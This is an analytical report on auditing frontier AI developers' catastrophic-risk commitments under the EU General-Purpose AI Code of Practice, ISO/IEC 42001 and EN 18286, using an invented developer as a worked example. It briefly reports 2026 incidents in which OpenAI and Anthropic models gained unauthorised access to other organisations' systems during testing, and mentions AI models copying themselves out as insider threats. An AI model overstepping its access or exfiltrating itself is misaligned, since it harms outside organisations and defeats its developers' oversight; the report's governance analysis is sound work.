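Under Commitment 1, a signatory must write and follow a Safety and Security Framework with a required list of contents. The framework must describe the company's risk levels ("systemic risk tiers"), the safeguards it would need at each tier, and how it decides whether a risk is acceptable. It must also estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached.

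The company must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk, and at least two weeks before it puts the model on the EU market. Within five business days of approval, it must give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

Signatories must reassess the framework at least every 12 months after a model's release, and sooner if they have reason to think it has become inadequate. The assessment must list and explain any occasions when the company did not follow its framework. This list is a good starting point for an auditor, who should be suspicious if it is empty.

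Some of the required contents are open to interpretation, so careful readers could outline a framework that meets the Code in different ways. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, drew up one such outline and marked which headings came directly from the numbered items in Measure 1.1 and which depended on its own reading of the requirement for a "high-level description" of all the company's processes.

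Under Commitment 2, on risk identification, the signatory must develop scenarios for each risk, but it decides how many and in how much detail, provided that they are "appropriate".

Commitment 3 covers the analysis of each risk. The company gathers background information, tests the model, works out how harm could occur, estimates its probability and severity, and monitors the model after release. The estimate can be a probability distribution or a single word such as "moderate", so an auditor may find that a company has met the requirement even though it disclosed very little about the size of the risk.

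The rules on testing are stricter. Tests must be valid and reproducible, and evaluators must be at least as skilled at drawing out the model's capabilities as the attackers in the company's scenarios. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of a suitable minimum period for most evaluations.

Suppose Tarn, the invented chatbot developer, signed the Code. Its yearly biology test sends 100 dangerous requests to the chatbot with the filters switched on. If one of Tarn's own scenarios involves an attacker who knows how to get round filters, but the biologists never try to get round them, the auditor can record a nonconformity. ISO/IEC 42001 has no equivalent requirement.

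### Deciding whether a risk is acceptable (Commitments 4 and 5)

Commitment 4 is the most important for catastrophic risk. For each of the four specified risks, a signatory must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must also explain how its use of the tiers ensures that risks are acceptable, and add a safety margin to allow for problems such as weak tests or safeguards that attackers may get around.

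A signatory may develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must take appropriate measures, such as withholding, restricting or recalling the model, and then assess the risks again before proceeding.

Tarn's limit of 20 successful requests out of 100 would not qualify as a tier, because it measures how well the filters work, not what the model can do. Tarn would need a tier such as "the model without filters enables a novice to complete step X", along with a margin. An auditor could record a nonconformity if either the tier or the margin were missing.

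The auditor would have more trouble if Tarn defined a proper tier but set it much too high. The tier must be "appropriate", and a recital says the text should be interpreted in light of its aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. An auditor could therefore argue that a reckless tier breaches Measure 4.1, which would not be possible under ISO/IEC 42001. But the Code does not say what any tier should be, so another auditor could reasonably disagree.

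Commitment 5 requires safety mitigations, such as filters or staged access, that are "sufficiently robust" against attempts to defeat them. The Code lists eight kinds of mitigation as examples but does not require any of them, and it does not specify how often a mitigation may fail.

### Security (Commitment 6)

Signatories must protect their models against theft and unauthorised access. Each company sets a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to withstand. These must at least include insiders, who can include AI models that try to copy themselves out, and non-state groups. The glossary describes such a group as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. The company must add any other attackers it expects, so it decides whether to include hostile governments.

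An appendix lists security measures in unusual detail, including a register of every device that stores the model's parameters (the numbers that make up a trained model), encryption with at least 256-bit security, and a check at least every six months of who and what has access. Companies may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but must justify the change to the AI Office.

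The security commitment is probably the easiest to audit, because security auditors already know how to test most of its measures. It does not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose parameters anyone can download.

### Reports, responsibilities and incidents (Commitments 7 to 10)

Before releasing a model, a signatory must write a Model Report for the AI Office. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It must include all test results relevant to understanding the risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. It must also compare the level of risk when safeguards are in place with the level when evaluators have drawn out the model's full capabilities.

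The conditions for failure are especially useful to an auditor. If Tarn wrote that its justification depends on attackers being unable to remove the filters, and researchers published a method for removing them in May, the auditor can check whether Tarn updated the report.

For each of its most capable models, a company must send the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months, unless an exception applies, such as when it will release a more capable model within a month. A company can only deliver a Model Report late, by up to 15 business days, if it provides an interim version and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith.

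Commitment 8 is about who inside the company is responsible for managing systemic risk. Commitment 9 covers serious incidents. The deadline for an initial report to the AI Office depends on the harm:

| Harm | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental rights duties | 15 days |

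The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement in an incident, so the auditor would need internal messages and logs to establish that date. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

Commitment 10 requires signatories to keep documentation for at least ten years after a model's release. They must publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. Customers and journalists may therefore see much less than the AI Office does.

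### What an auditor could check as written

Nearly every commitment combines requirements that two auditors would judge in the same way with others that depend on the signatory's own standard.

| Subject | Checkable as written | Left to the signatory |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Copy sent to the AI Office within five business days, reassessment at least every 12 months | Whether the framework is "state-of-the-art" |
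| Risk identification | All four specified risks assessed | Number and detail of scenarios |
| Risk analysis | An estimate of probability and severity exists | Whether the testing methods are "appropriate" |
| Acceptable risk | Measurable tiers, at least one of them not yet reached | Where the tiers lie and how wide the margin is |
| Safety mitigations | Model Report describes each mitigation and its limitations | What counts as "sufficiently robust" |
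| Security | Device register, access checks at least every six months | Which attackers to expect beyond the minimum |
| Model Report | Delivered by release, five random samples per relevant test | How much detail is proportionate to the risk |
| Incidents | Reports within 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Whether a suspected link to the model is reasonably likely |
| Documentation | Kept for at least ten years | Whether publishing a summary is "necessary" |

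The items in the middle column mostly concern timing and whether documents exist, while those in the right column largely determine how safe the model is. ISO/IEC 42001 has a similar split, but the Code gives signatories less discretion, since they cannot drop the four risks and must test their models and justify their tiers.

Signatories must also document why they chose a particular practice. Suppose Tarn used an old set of biology questions when better tests existed. An auditor could ask Tarn for its reasons and record a nonconformity if it had none. If the reasons were poor, the finding would depend on the auditor's own expertise in biology and testing.

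### A worked case: who is responsible for risk

Measure 8.1 seems easy to audit because it refers to job titles and committees. It requires a company to define four responsibilities: overseeing risk management, owning the risks, supporting and monitoring risk management, and giving assurance that it is adequate. The company must allocate these across its board, executives, operational teams and any internal or external auditors, as suits its structure.

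The Code then describes one arrangement that it presumes to be good enough. This presumption operates only within the Code and has nothing to do with the legal presumption that harmonised standards provide. Here is how an auditor could apply it to Tarn:

| Responsibility | Arrangement that the Code presumes is enough | What the auditor finds at Tarn | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A specific board committee or an independent body oversees risk management | Minutes show that the board gave the task to its risk committee | Yes |
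| Ownership | Executives who run activities such as research or product development manage the risks these create | The head of research owns the risks and has delegated parts to named managers | Yes |
| Support and monitoring | At least one executive monitors risk management and does not also run research or product development | The vice president for safety took over product launches in April | No |
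| Assurance | A named person, with an internal audit function or equivalent, reports to the board on whether the processes are adequate | The board named the chief lawyer, but Tarn has no internal audit function | No |

Two auditors should agree on all four answers. They may still disagree about whether Tarn has breached Measure 8.1, because a company that departs from the model arrangement can argue that its own allocation of responsibilities is suitable. The basic requirement mentions internal auditors only "if available". The model arrangement itself applies "as appropriate" to the risks, and its conditions are looser for small and medium-sized companies. If Tarn were small enough, one executive could do the monitoring while still being responsible for product launches, and a periodic assessment by the board would replace internal audit.

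The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which the EU Publications Office released on 28 October, tries to settle such questions. It interprets Commitment 8 using the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of each provision. It also draws on best practice in other safety-critical industries and on two EU principles: proportionality and a preference for readings that give a rule practical effect. It sets priorities for the commitment's three measures and provides a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1, which it identifies as most in need of clarification.

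A checklist improves reliability because auditors who use it ask the same questions and have to explain the same gaps. It does not amend the Code, so a company that fails an item has not necessarily broken its commitment. Under the Code, however, the chapter is to be interpreted in line with AI Office guidance on the AI Act. The report's listed author is the Commission department that contains the AI Office, but it is not clear that this makes the checklist official guidance.

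*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades developers' frameworks partly on whether they provide for similar roles, namely an executive risk officer, an internal audit function and a board committee on risk. Outside researchers who read a framework can see whether a company describes a role. An auditor could also check whether anyone does the job, for example by reading committee minutes and interviewing the risk officer.

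The rest of Commitment 8 is harder to audit. Measure 8.2 requires that the people responsible have enough staff, money, information and computing power, and Measure 8.3 requires a "healthy risk culture". The Code suggests signs of such a culture, including anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns. An auditor can check whether Tarn ran a survey and what the results were, but the Code does not oblige Tarn to run one.

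### Independent external evaluators

A signatory must have qualified outsiders test its model for each systemic risk, in addition to running its own tests. The evaluators must know the field, have experience testing models, and be able to keep information secure. The signatory must give them adequate access, information, time and resources.

An "independent" evaluator does not depend on the company financially, operationally or managerially, and is free to reach its own conclusions. The Code does not specify how much income from one developer would amount to financial dependence, so it would be hard to judge whether a small testing firm that earns half its revenue from Tarn is independent.

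One of the two exceptions is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one that the company has reason to consider safe. The new model must score no higher, or only negligibly higher, on relevant benchmarks, and the company must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm. This exception makes sense for a cheaper version of an existing model, but should not help a developer that releases its most capable model yet.

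The other exception applies when the company cannot find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, for instance a public call open for 20 business days. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. An auditor can check the dates of the call and the applications the company rejected. The exception does not cover a company that is only short of time.

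After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of external evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they normally may not delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

The Polish broadcaster TVN24 reports in *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko"* that the Commission has since sent companies guidance on how to carry out external evaluations. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that advanced models are increasingly difficult to evaluate and that the work needs expertise and enough time.

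These evaluators test models but do not check whether a company keeps its other commitments, such as reporting incidents on time. For those commitments, the Code requires internal assurance, with external assurance "as appropriate", so a signatory can comply without hiring an independent auditor. Even outside security reviews are mandatory only if the company's own expertise is inadequate.

### The Code's legal weight

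Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to test their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Under Article 55(2), they may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out that relying on a code gives no presumption of conformity. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) makes the common mistake of claiming that it does. The Code's objectives, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, state that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

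The Code nevertheless has official approval. Under Article 56, the AI Office encourages the drafting of codes, and the European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, assess whether the codes are adequate. The Commission reports that both have confirmed the Code is an adequate way for providers to demonstrate compliance. It has promised to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they adhere to the Code. Other providers must show compliance by alternative adequate means. When the Commission sets a fine under Article 101, it must take into account commitments made in codes of practice.

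A signatory that breaks a measure in the Code has not automatically broken the law, and could still argue that it met its legal duty in another way. But the breach gives the AI Office an obvious place to start investigating.

The criteria can also change. According to the European Commission, the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and invite signatories to sign any updated text, and signatories can withdraw at any time. As with OpenAI's framework, an auditor must check which version applied during the audited period, and whether the company was still a signatory.

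### Who signed

The Commission's list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to the news site Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). According to the website AI for Less Suffering, which quotes the Commission's page, Cohere and IBM are also listed, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. For an audit of catastrophic risk, xAI's partial signature is equivalent to a full one, because the two chapters it left out cover transparency and copyright.

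Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, announced in July 2025 that the company would not sign the Code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Meta still has to comply with the Act if it provides a model with systemic risk in the EU, but an auditor could not treat the Code as a commitment Meta had made.

On 31 July, two days before enforcement began, Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI had outlined how its practices match the Code. The outline is useful as a list of claims for an auditor to test, but it is the company's own account.

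### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Models on the market before the duties applied have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office can request documents (Article 91), evaluate a model itself (Article 92) and require corrective measures (Article 93). Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the maximum fine for a model provider as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

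The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. His date seems more likely, because his firm represents model providers and he quotes the requests' title, so he has probably seen one. The AI Office may also have sent them on more than one day.

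The accounts also differ on how binding the requests were. Mätzler says they were titled "Simple request for information". For certain AI systems, according to Mondaq, a company need not answer a simple request but risks a fine if its answer is misleading. But Mondaq treats requests to model providers as legally binding, with possible fines for ignoring them. If Mondaq is right, the title made little practical difference.

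One set of requests covered safety, security, external evaluations and monitoring after release, and the other covered copyright and training data. Virkkunen said the first went to about 10 companies and the second to about 20, and confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients. Mondaq reports that the copyright set alone went to more than 30 companies. An AFP article in The New Indian Express, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, gives a total of just over 30 requests, which fits Virkkunen's figures better.

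Mätzler infers from the requests that the AI Office expects providers to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. If he is right, the Code is becoming the benchmark even for companies that refused to sign it.

On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the enforcement to the summer's incidents, in which OpenAI and Anthropic models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews article, says the AI Office sent its requests after finding the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient. Virkkunen's description of these requests matches the August set on safety, so they may be the same.

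The incidents happened during testing, and whether the law applies at that stage is disputed. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told AFP that the rules do not cover research, testing or development. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that the Commission can enforce the rules from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market.

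The Code is clearer than the Act on this point, because signatories commit to assessing risks and reporting serious incidents throughout a model's life, including during development. If the unauthorised access amounted to a serious cybersecurity breach, the companies had five days to report it after learning that their models were involved. The reports go to the AI Office, so outsiders cannot check whether the companies met this deadline.

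The AI Office also clarifies the Code through the Signatory Taskforce, a group of signatories that it chairs. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that, at the group's fourth meeting on 17 July 2026, the AI Office explained that monitoring after release can include analysing how people use a model, and that the results feed into the risk assessment.

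The AI Office also restricted "marginal risk" clauses, which let a developer judge a model by the danger it adds to what other companies' models already pose. Under such a clause, a developer could relax its safeguards because a competitor had done so. Signatories may now rely on one only in exceptional circumstances, with strict evidence and procedures. This helps auditors, who would otherwise have little basis for rejecting the argument that competitors have weaker safeguards. But auditors still need to know what evidence is strict enough, and the companies that will have to provide it sit on the taskforce.

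### Who checks, and who publishes

The company checks itself first, through its yearly framework assessment and internal assurance. The AI Office is the only outside body with legal power to check adherence to the Safety and Security chapter. The Code has no certificate and no accredited certifier.

The AI Office has about 125 staff, according to AFP. The drafting chairs had recommended 100 for the AI safety unit alone and 200 for the whole team implementing the Act. The office can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. These are modest resources for checking perhaps ten of the most advanced developers in any depth while also doing the office's other work.

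By early December 2026, the Commission did not appear to have published a finding on whether any named developer had complied with the Code. Regnier said the requests had made companies hand over information, but declined to give details. Arab48 notes that a request does not establish a breach. A customer can therefore find out whether a company signed the Code, but not whether the AI Office thinks it complies.

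Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that better access will not solve the problem, because the AI Office holds providers to definitions they partly set themselves. Developers choose what "safe" means, which tests count as conclusive and when to stop testing, and nobody makes them disclose these as decisions. The last point is a little too strong for signatories, who must give the AI Office reasons for their tiers and for proceeding with a release, but it fairly describes what the public sees. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. Outsiders could then compare Tarn's definition of acceptable risk with its competitors', which they cannot do from a list of signatories.

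## Which catastrophic-risk commitments do these documents leave out?

Frontier developers' own safety frameworks deal almost entirely with catastrophic risk, so they are a good basis for checking what the three documents leave out. Anthropic's policy of 8 July 2026, OpenAI's framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which reached its third version in September 2025, together contain about a dozen kinds of commitment. The comparison is imperfect because developers can weaken their frameworks, as Anthropic has done with some of its promises.

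### What developers promise

All three companies have capability thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it with potentially catastrophic results. It reaches the higher one if it can replace the scarce specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. According to the footnotes, such a team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs, the specialists number in the hundreds worldwide, and the harm must be at least comparable to that of COVID-19.

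OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have thresholds for cyber attack. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model at the Critical level can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Anthropic has no cyber threshold, which is surprising because its models broke into other organisations' systems during tests.

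Each company also has a threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic's is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the rate of AI progress at least doubles, probably because of automation. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

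Even with this arithmetic, the threshold is hard to audit. METR saw extensive non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. It agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its early-warning threshold. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. The next day, it stated in a share prospectus that it had met the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that it relied on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

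This matters because different duties start at different moments. Anthropic's commitment to delay development when it has a clear lead covers a model it "will imminently develop". Its commitment to obtain an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report covers only models it concludes have crossed the threshold. An auditor could decide that in November the model fit the first description but not the second.

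#### Safeguards and stopping

The companies tie safeguards to their thresholds in different ways. OpenAI requires them before deployment at its High threshold and during development at its Critical one, according to The Decoder. For its lower weapons threshold, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as robust as its present ones, including filters on requests and answers, access controls and rewards for people who find weaknesses. It no longer lists the controls that future models will need, because it found such lists "overly rigid". *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%, so a company has an obvious reason to want some discretion over its safeguards.

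Anthropic's original policy committed it to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The July 2026 version requires a delay in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic has not yet matched their overall reduction in risk. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases, but an auditor can't base a nonconformity on how strongly a company considered something.

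Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which the least careful developers set the pace if a careful one stops while others continue. The policy argument is serious, but the change makes the commitment much harder to audit, since the auditor now needs evidence about other companies' models.

#### Model weights and internal use

Anyone who steals a model's parameters, or "weights", can run it without the developer's filters. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry protect models above its higher thresholds at roughly the fourth of five security levels defined by RAND, a US research institute, but it does not promise to reach that level alone. Google DeepMind also uses RAND's scale to recommend security levels for its thresholds.

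For models that staff use before release, Anthropic mainly promises disclosure. Its risk reports must cover any unreleased model that adds significantly to the risks from misalignment or automated research, and must always cover one that does large-scale, fully autonomous research. If such a model appears between reports, the company must publish an analysis within 30 days of recognising the added risk.

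Companies may also keep their legal compliance documents separate from their main policies. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices align with the Code and with California's law. The company noted that its main framework includes internal practices beyond current legal requirements. Anthropic also handles legal duties in separate documents. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a complaint by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic's compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment. If he is right, an auditor who used only that framework would miss the commitments on internal use in the main policy.

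#### Tests, outsiders, incidents and changes

Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, and the information in it must be no more than 30 days old on publication. Its record shows how a precise promise can work as a criterion. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities (Anthropic, 2026). It then extended the interval to six months because, it said, rushed tests are worse. That is reasonable, but the episode also shows that a company can loosen a strict criterion after missing it.

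OpenAI provides for third-party evaluations and stress tests. Anthropic's outside reviewers comment on a whole risk report, and neither they nor their organisation may have a financial interest in the company. Anthropic's policy is weaker on incidents. Staff can report breaches of the policy, and the company must investigate. It must tell the board promptly if a confirmed breach involves a material safety risk, and it "may" tell the public but is not required to.

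To change the policy, Anthropic must get its board's approval, consult a separate trust that helps govern the company, and publish the new text by the day it takes effect. It changed the policy four times between 2 April and 8 July 2026.

### Twelve commitments against three documents

In the table, "fixed" means the document sets a minimum that the company cannot lower. "Process" means the company must have a procedure or make a decision, but chooses the content. "Absent" means the document has no requirement for an auditor to cite.

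| Commitment | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold for biological and chemical weapons | Absent | Absent | Process |
| Capability threshold for cyber attack | Absent | Absent | Process |
| Capability threshold for automated AI research | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Safeguards due at each threshold | Process | Process | Process |
| Conditions for halting training or release | Process | Process | Process |
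| Protection of model weights | Absent | Absent | Fixed |
| Rules for internal use | Process | Absent | Process |
| Quality of capability tests | Process | Process | Process |
| Timing of capability tests | Process | Process | Fixed |
| Outside testing | Absent | Absent | Fixed |
| Incident reporting | Process | Fixed | Fixed |
| Changes to the framework itself | Process | Process | Fixed |

The EN 18286 column applies to a developer that sells a high-risk system built on its model. For the model alone, every entry in that column would be "absent". The ISO/IEC 42001 column is also generous, because it counts controls that a company can exclude if it justifies doing so.

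The Code has five fixed entries, EN 18286 has one and ISO/IEC 42001 has none. No document fixes a capability threshold or the safeguards that go with it, which are the central parts of a safety framework.

### Marks that could be disputed

The Code's weapons and cyber thresholds are not classed as "fixed" because each company decides where its tiers lie. Signatories must define measurable tiers for these risks, but two signatories could set them at very different levels of danger and both have the required document.

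The Code's "absent" entry for automated AI research is the least certain. The Code requires a tier for loss of control and mentions AI that creates or improves other AI as one way control could be lost. A developer could therefore base its tier on automated research, but it could instead use a model's ability to copy itself to other computers, and an auditor would then have no grounds to demand a research threshold as well.

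The entries on halting for ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 concern only release. Under one ISO/IEC 42001 control, a company ensures that "appropriate requirements" are met before deployment. Under EN 18286, a provider must plan how it will show conformity before it sells the system. Neither standard has a rule for stopping a training run. The Code also applies to development, but its entry is "process" because the company decides when a risk is unacceptable.

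Even so, the Code is stricter than Anthropic's own policy on this point. A signatory may not proceed with a model whose risks it has found unacceptable, whether or not its competitors are careful. Anthropic signed the Code, so in Europe it has accepted a condition that it dropped from its voluntary commitments.

The "fixed" label for model weights can be challenged because signatories can replace the listed security measures, but the minimum set of attackers they must defend against stays the same. Test quality could arguably be labelled "fixed" too, since evaluators must match the skill of the attackers in the company's scenarios. But a company whose scenarios assume unskilled attackers can meet this requirement with low-skilled evaluators.

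An ISO/IEC 42001 audit is an outside check, but the certifier examines the management system and does not test the model. Outside assessors examine some high-risk products under the AI Act's procedures, but EN 18286 does not require them.

EN 18286 has one "fixed" mark because the reporting procedures it requires must meet the Act's deadlines. These procedures cover serious incidents involving high-risk systems, so a developer whose general chatbot helped somebody attack a power station would not have to report the incident under this standard.

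For changes to the framework, the Code fixes the yearly reassessment and the requirement to send the AI Office a copy. A company can still raise a tier, but it must do so in view of its regulator, which is a real improvement on raising it alone.

### One biological-weapons threshold in three audits

Suppose Tarn, the invented chatbot developer, replaces its limit of 20 successful requests out of 100 with one modelled on Anthropic's lower threshold. A model now counts as dangerous if, without its filters, it "significantly" helps science graduates with the work involved in a biological attack. Tarn promises to install stronger filters and check who its users are before releasing such a model.

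Tarn recruits 40 graduates and gives them a harmless laboratory task that resembles the dangerous one. Of the 20 who use the model, 12 finish the task, compared with 5 of the 20 who have only the internet. The success rate is 2.4 times as high with the model. Tarn had decided beforehand that "significantly" means at least threefold, so it releases the model with the old filters.

Under ISO/IEC 42001, the auditor has no complaint about "threefold". Tarn set the criterion, got approval and applied it. But the risk assessment must also give consistent and valid results, and a trial this small hardly can. A standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval for the multiplier of about 1 to 5.6, so a second trial could easily put the model above the threshold. The auditor could write:

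> The organisation does not conform to clause 6.1.2. The trial is too small for repeated assessments to produce consistent results, and the organisation cannot show whether the model is above or below its own threshold.

Tarn can correct this by testing more people, or by raising the threshold to tenfold, which would put 2.4 safely below it and leave the next auditor with nothing to object to.

An auditor using EN 18286 would record no finding, because the chatbot is not a high-risk system. If they were auditing Tarn's recruitment product, they could most usefully note in the report that the audit did not cover the model's biological capabilities, so that readers don't assume it did.

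The Code gives the auditor much more to work with:

> Nonconformity, Commitment 4. The signatory applied no safety margin, although its trial was compatible with a multiplier well above its tier.

> Nonconformity, Commitment 3. No independent external evaluator tested the model for biological risk, and neither exception applied.

The second finding assumes that this is Tarn's most capable model yet and that Tarn never looked for an evaluator. An auditor could also ask for the reasoning behind "threefold", though auditors might disagree about whether it was good enough.

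If 18 graduates had finished with the model's help, the multiplier would be 3.6 and Tarn would have broken its own promise by releasing with the old filters. An auditor using the Code could then record a nonconformity, and so could an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor if Tarn had made its safety framework part of the management system. The choice between these two documents matters much less when a company has clearly broken a clear promise.

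### Gaps on both sides

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, October 2025), led by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is a broader comparison. It compares the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and related standards, including the one for medical devices. It leaves out ISO/IEC 42001 because risk management is only one component of a management system. The results are still relevant to ISO/IEC 42001 because a company can consult ISO/IEC 23894 for guidance when setting the risk criteria that ISO/IEC 42001 requires.

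They found the standards mature but abstract. The general risk standards do not explicitly address reporting serious incidents, and third-party testing rarely appears in any of the standards. They also found no equivalent of the early indicators that some developers use to decide when a model needs deeper tests. Measures such as misuse filters and staged release are also rare. These gaps are partly due to age, since ISO reviews its standards every five years and the AI risk standards date from a time when a system usually had one purpose.

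The frameworks, by contrast, name the dangers and the tests, but Ziosi and colleagues found that companies seldom explain why they set a threshold where they do. Anthropic was among the most explicit, and it explained that it had loosely modelled its levels on the US government's biosafety levels. Companies also tend not to connect a capability to the likelihood or severity of harm, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's High level represents the same amount of risk in biology as in cybersecurity.

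Aviation has an example of a justified criterion. Regulators accept less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying. Engineers can design to that limit and auditors can check their calculations. AI developers lack the accident data to do the same for biological weapons, but they could at least state how much additional risk they think a threshold allows and how sure they are.

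Ziosi and colleagues recommend applying the standards' discipline to the subject matter of the frontier developers' frameworks. The Code already does some of this. Signatories have to explain their risk tiers, estimate probability and severity, and allow for uncertainty, as in the standards, while the named risks and outside evaluations come from the developers' frameworks. This makes the Code a better starting point for a future standard than either the existing standards or the frameworks alone.

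The comparison covers only published documents, and the researchers acknowledge that companies may do more internally than they publish. It is also already out of date for Anthropic. In 2025 the company's framework attached a defined set of safeguards to each level, which Ziosi and colleagues counted among the strengths that standards were supposed to draw on. The 2026 version instead calls for a strong argument that risk is low, which is more abstract.

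### How far published practice already matched the Code

The Code seems to ask mostly for things that some developers have already done, so its gaps are harder to explain by what was feasible. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures* (Stelling et al., 2025) searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies, including safety frameworks and the reports that accompany new models, for passages relevant to each safety and security measure. For most measures, it found passages from at least five companies.

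They used the third draft of the Code, from March 2025, which had 16 safety and security commitments. The final text has ten, so their results do not carry over measure by measure. They also did not assess compliance. A relevant passage shows only that a company has written about a subject, perhaps in one vague sentence. If five companies out of a dozen or more have such a passage, most still have none.

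The study is good evidence that the drafters mostly built on existing practice, but weak evidence of how well developers follow that practice, which is what an auditor needs to know. It also suggests that the drafters did not leave thresholds open for lack of examples, since several developers had published thresholds by then. Agreeing on a threshold that would bind all of them is a different and harder problem.

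### Can a company bring catastrophic risk into scope itself?

Defenders of generic standards can reasonably reply to the table that ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't mention most hazards, including biological weapons. If a developer includes catastrophic risk in the scope of its management system, every process the standard requires applies to that risk, from risk assessment to corrective action.

There is a good argument for identifying risks without a predefined list. Ziosi and colleagues point out that risk standards describe how to find risks but don't list them, whereas most developers start from a list. Lists go out of date and reflect choices that outsiders may question. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* moved persuasion out of the framework in 2025 and put nuclear and radiological risks in a category for further research, without the thresholds that apply to biology. Anthropic's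 list has no cyber threshold. A company that started without a list and honestly asked what could go wrong with its models would have found it hard to omit cyber attacks after the summer of 2026.

Internal auditors already work in much this way. Gomez and colleagues describe a model in which auditors base their plan on the company's own risk profile and the board approves the plan. If a developer's risk profile ranked biological misuse first, its auditors would focus on it even if no standard required them to.

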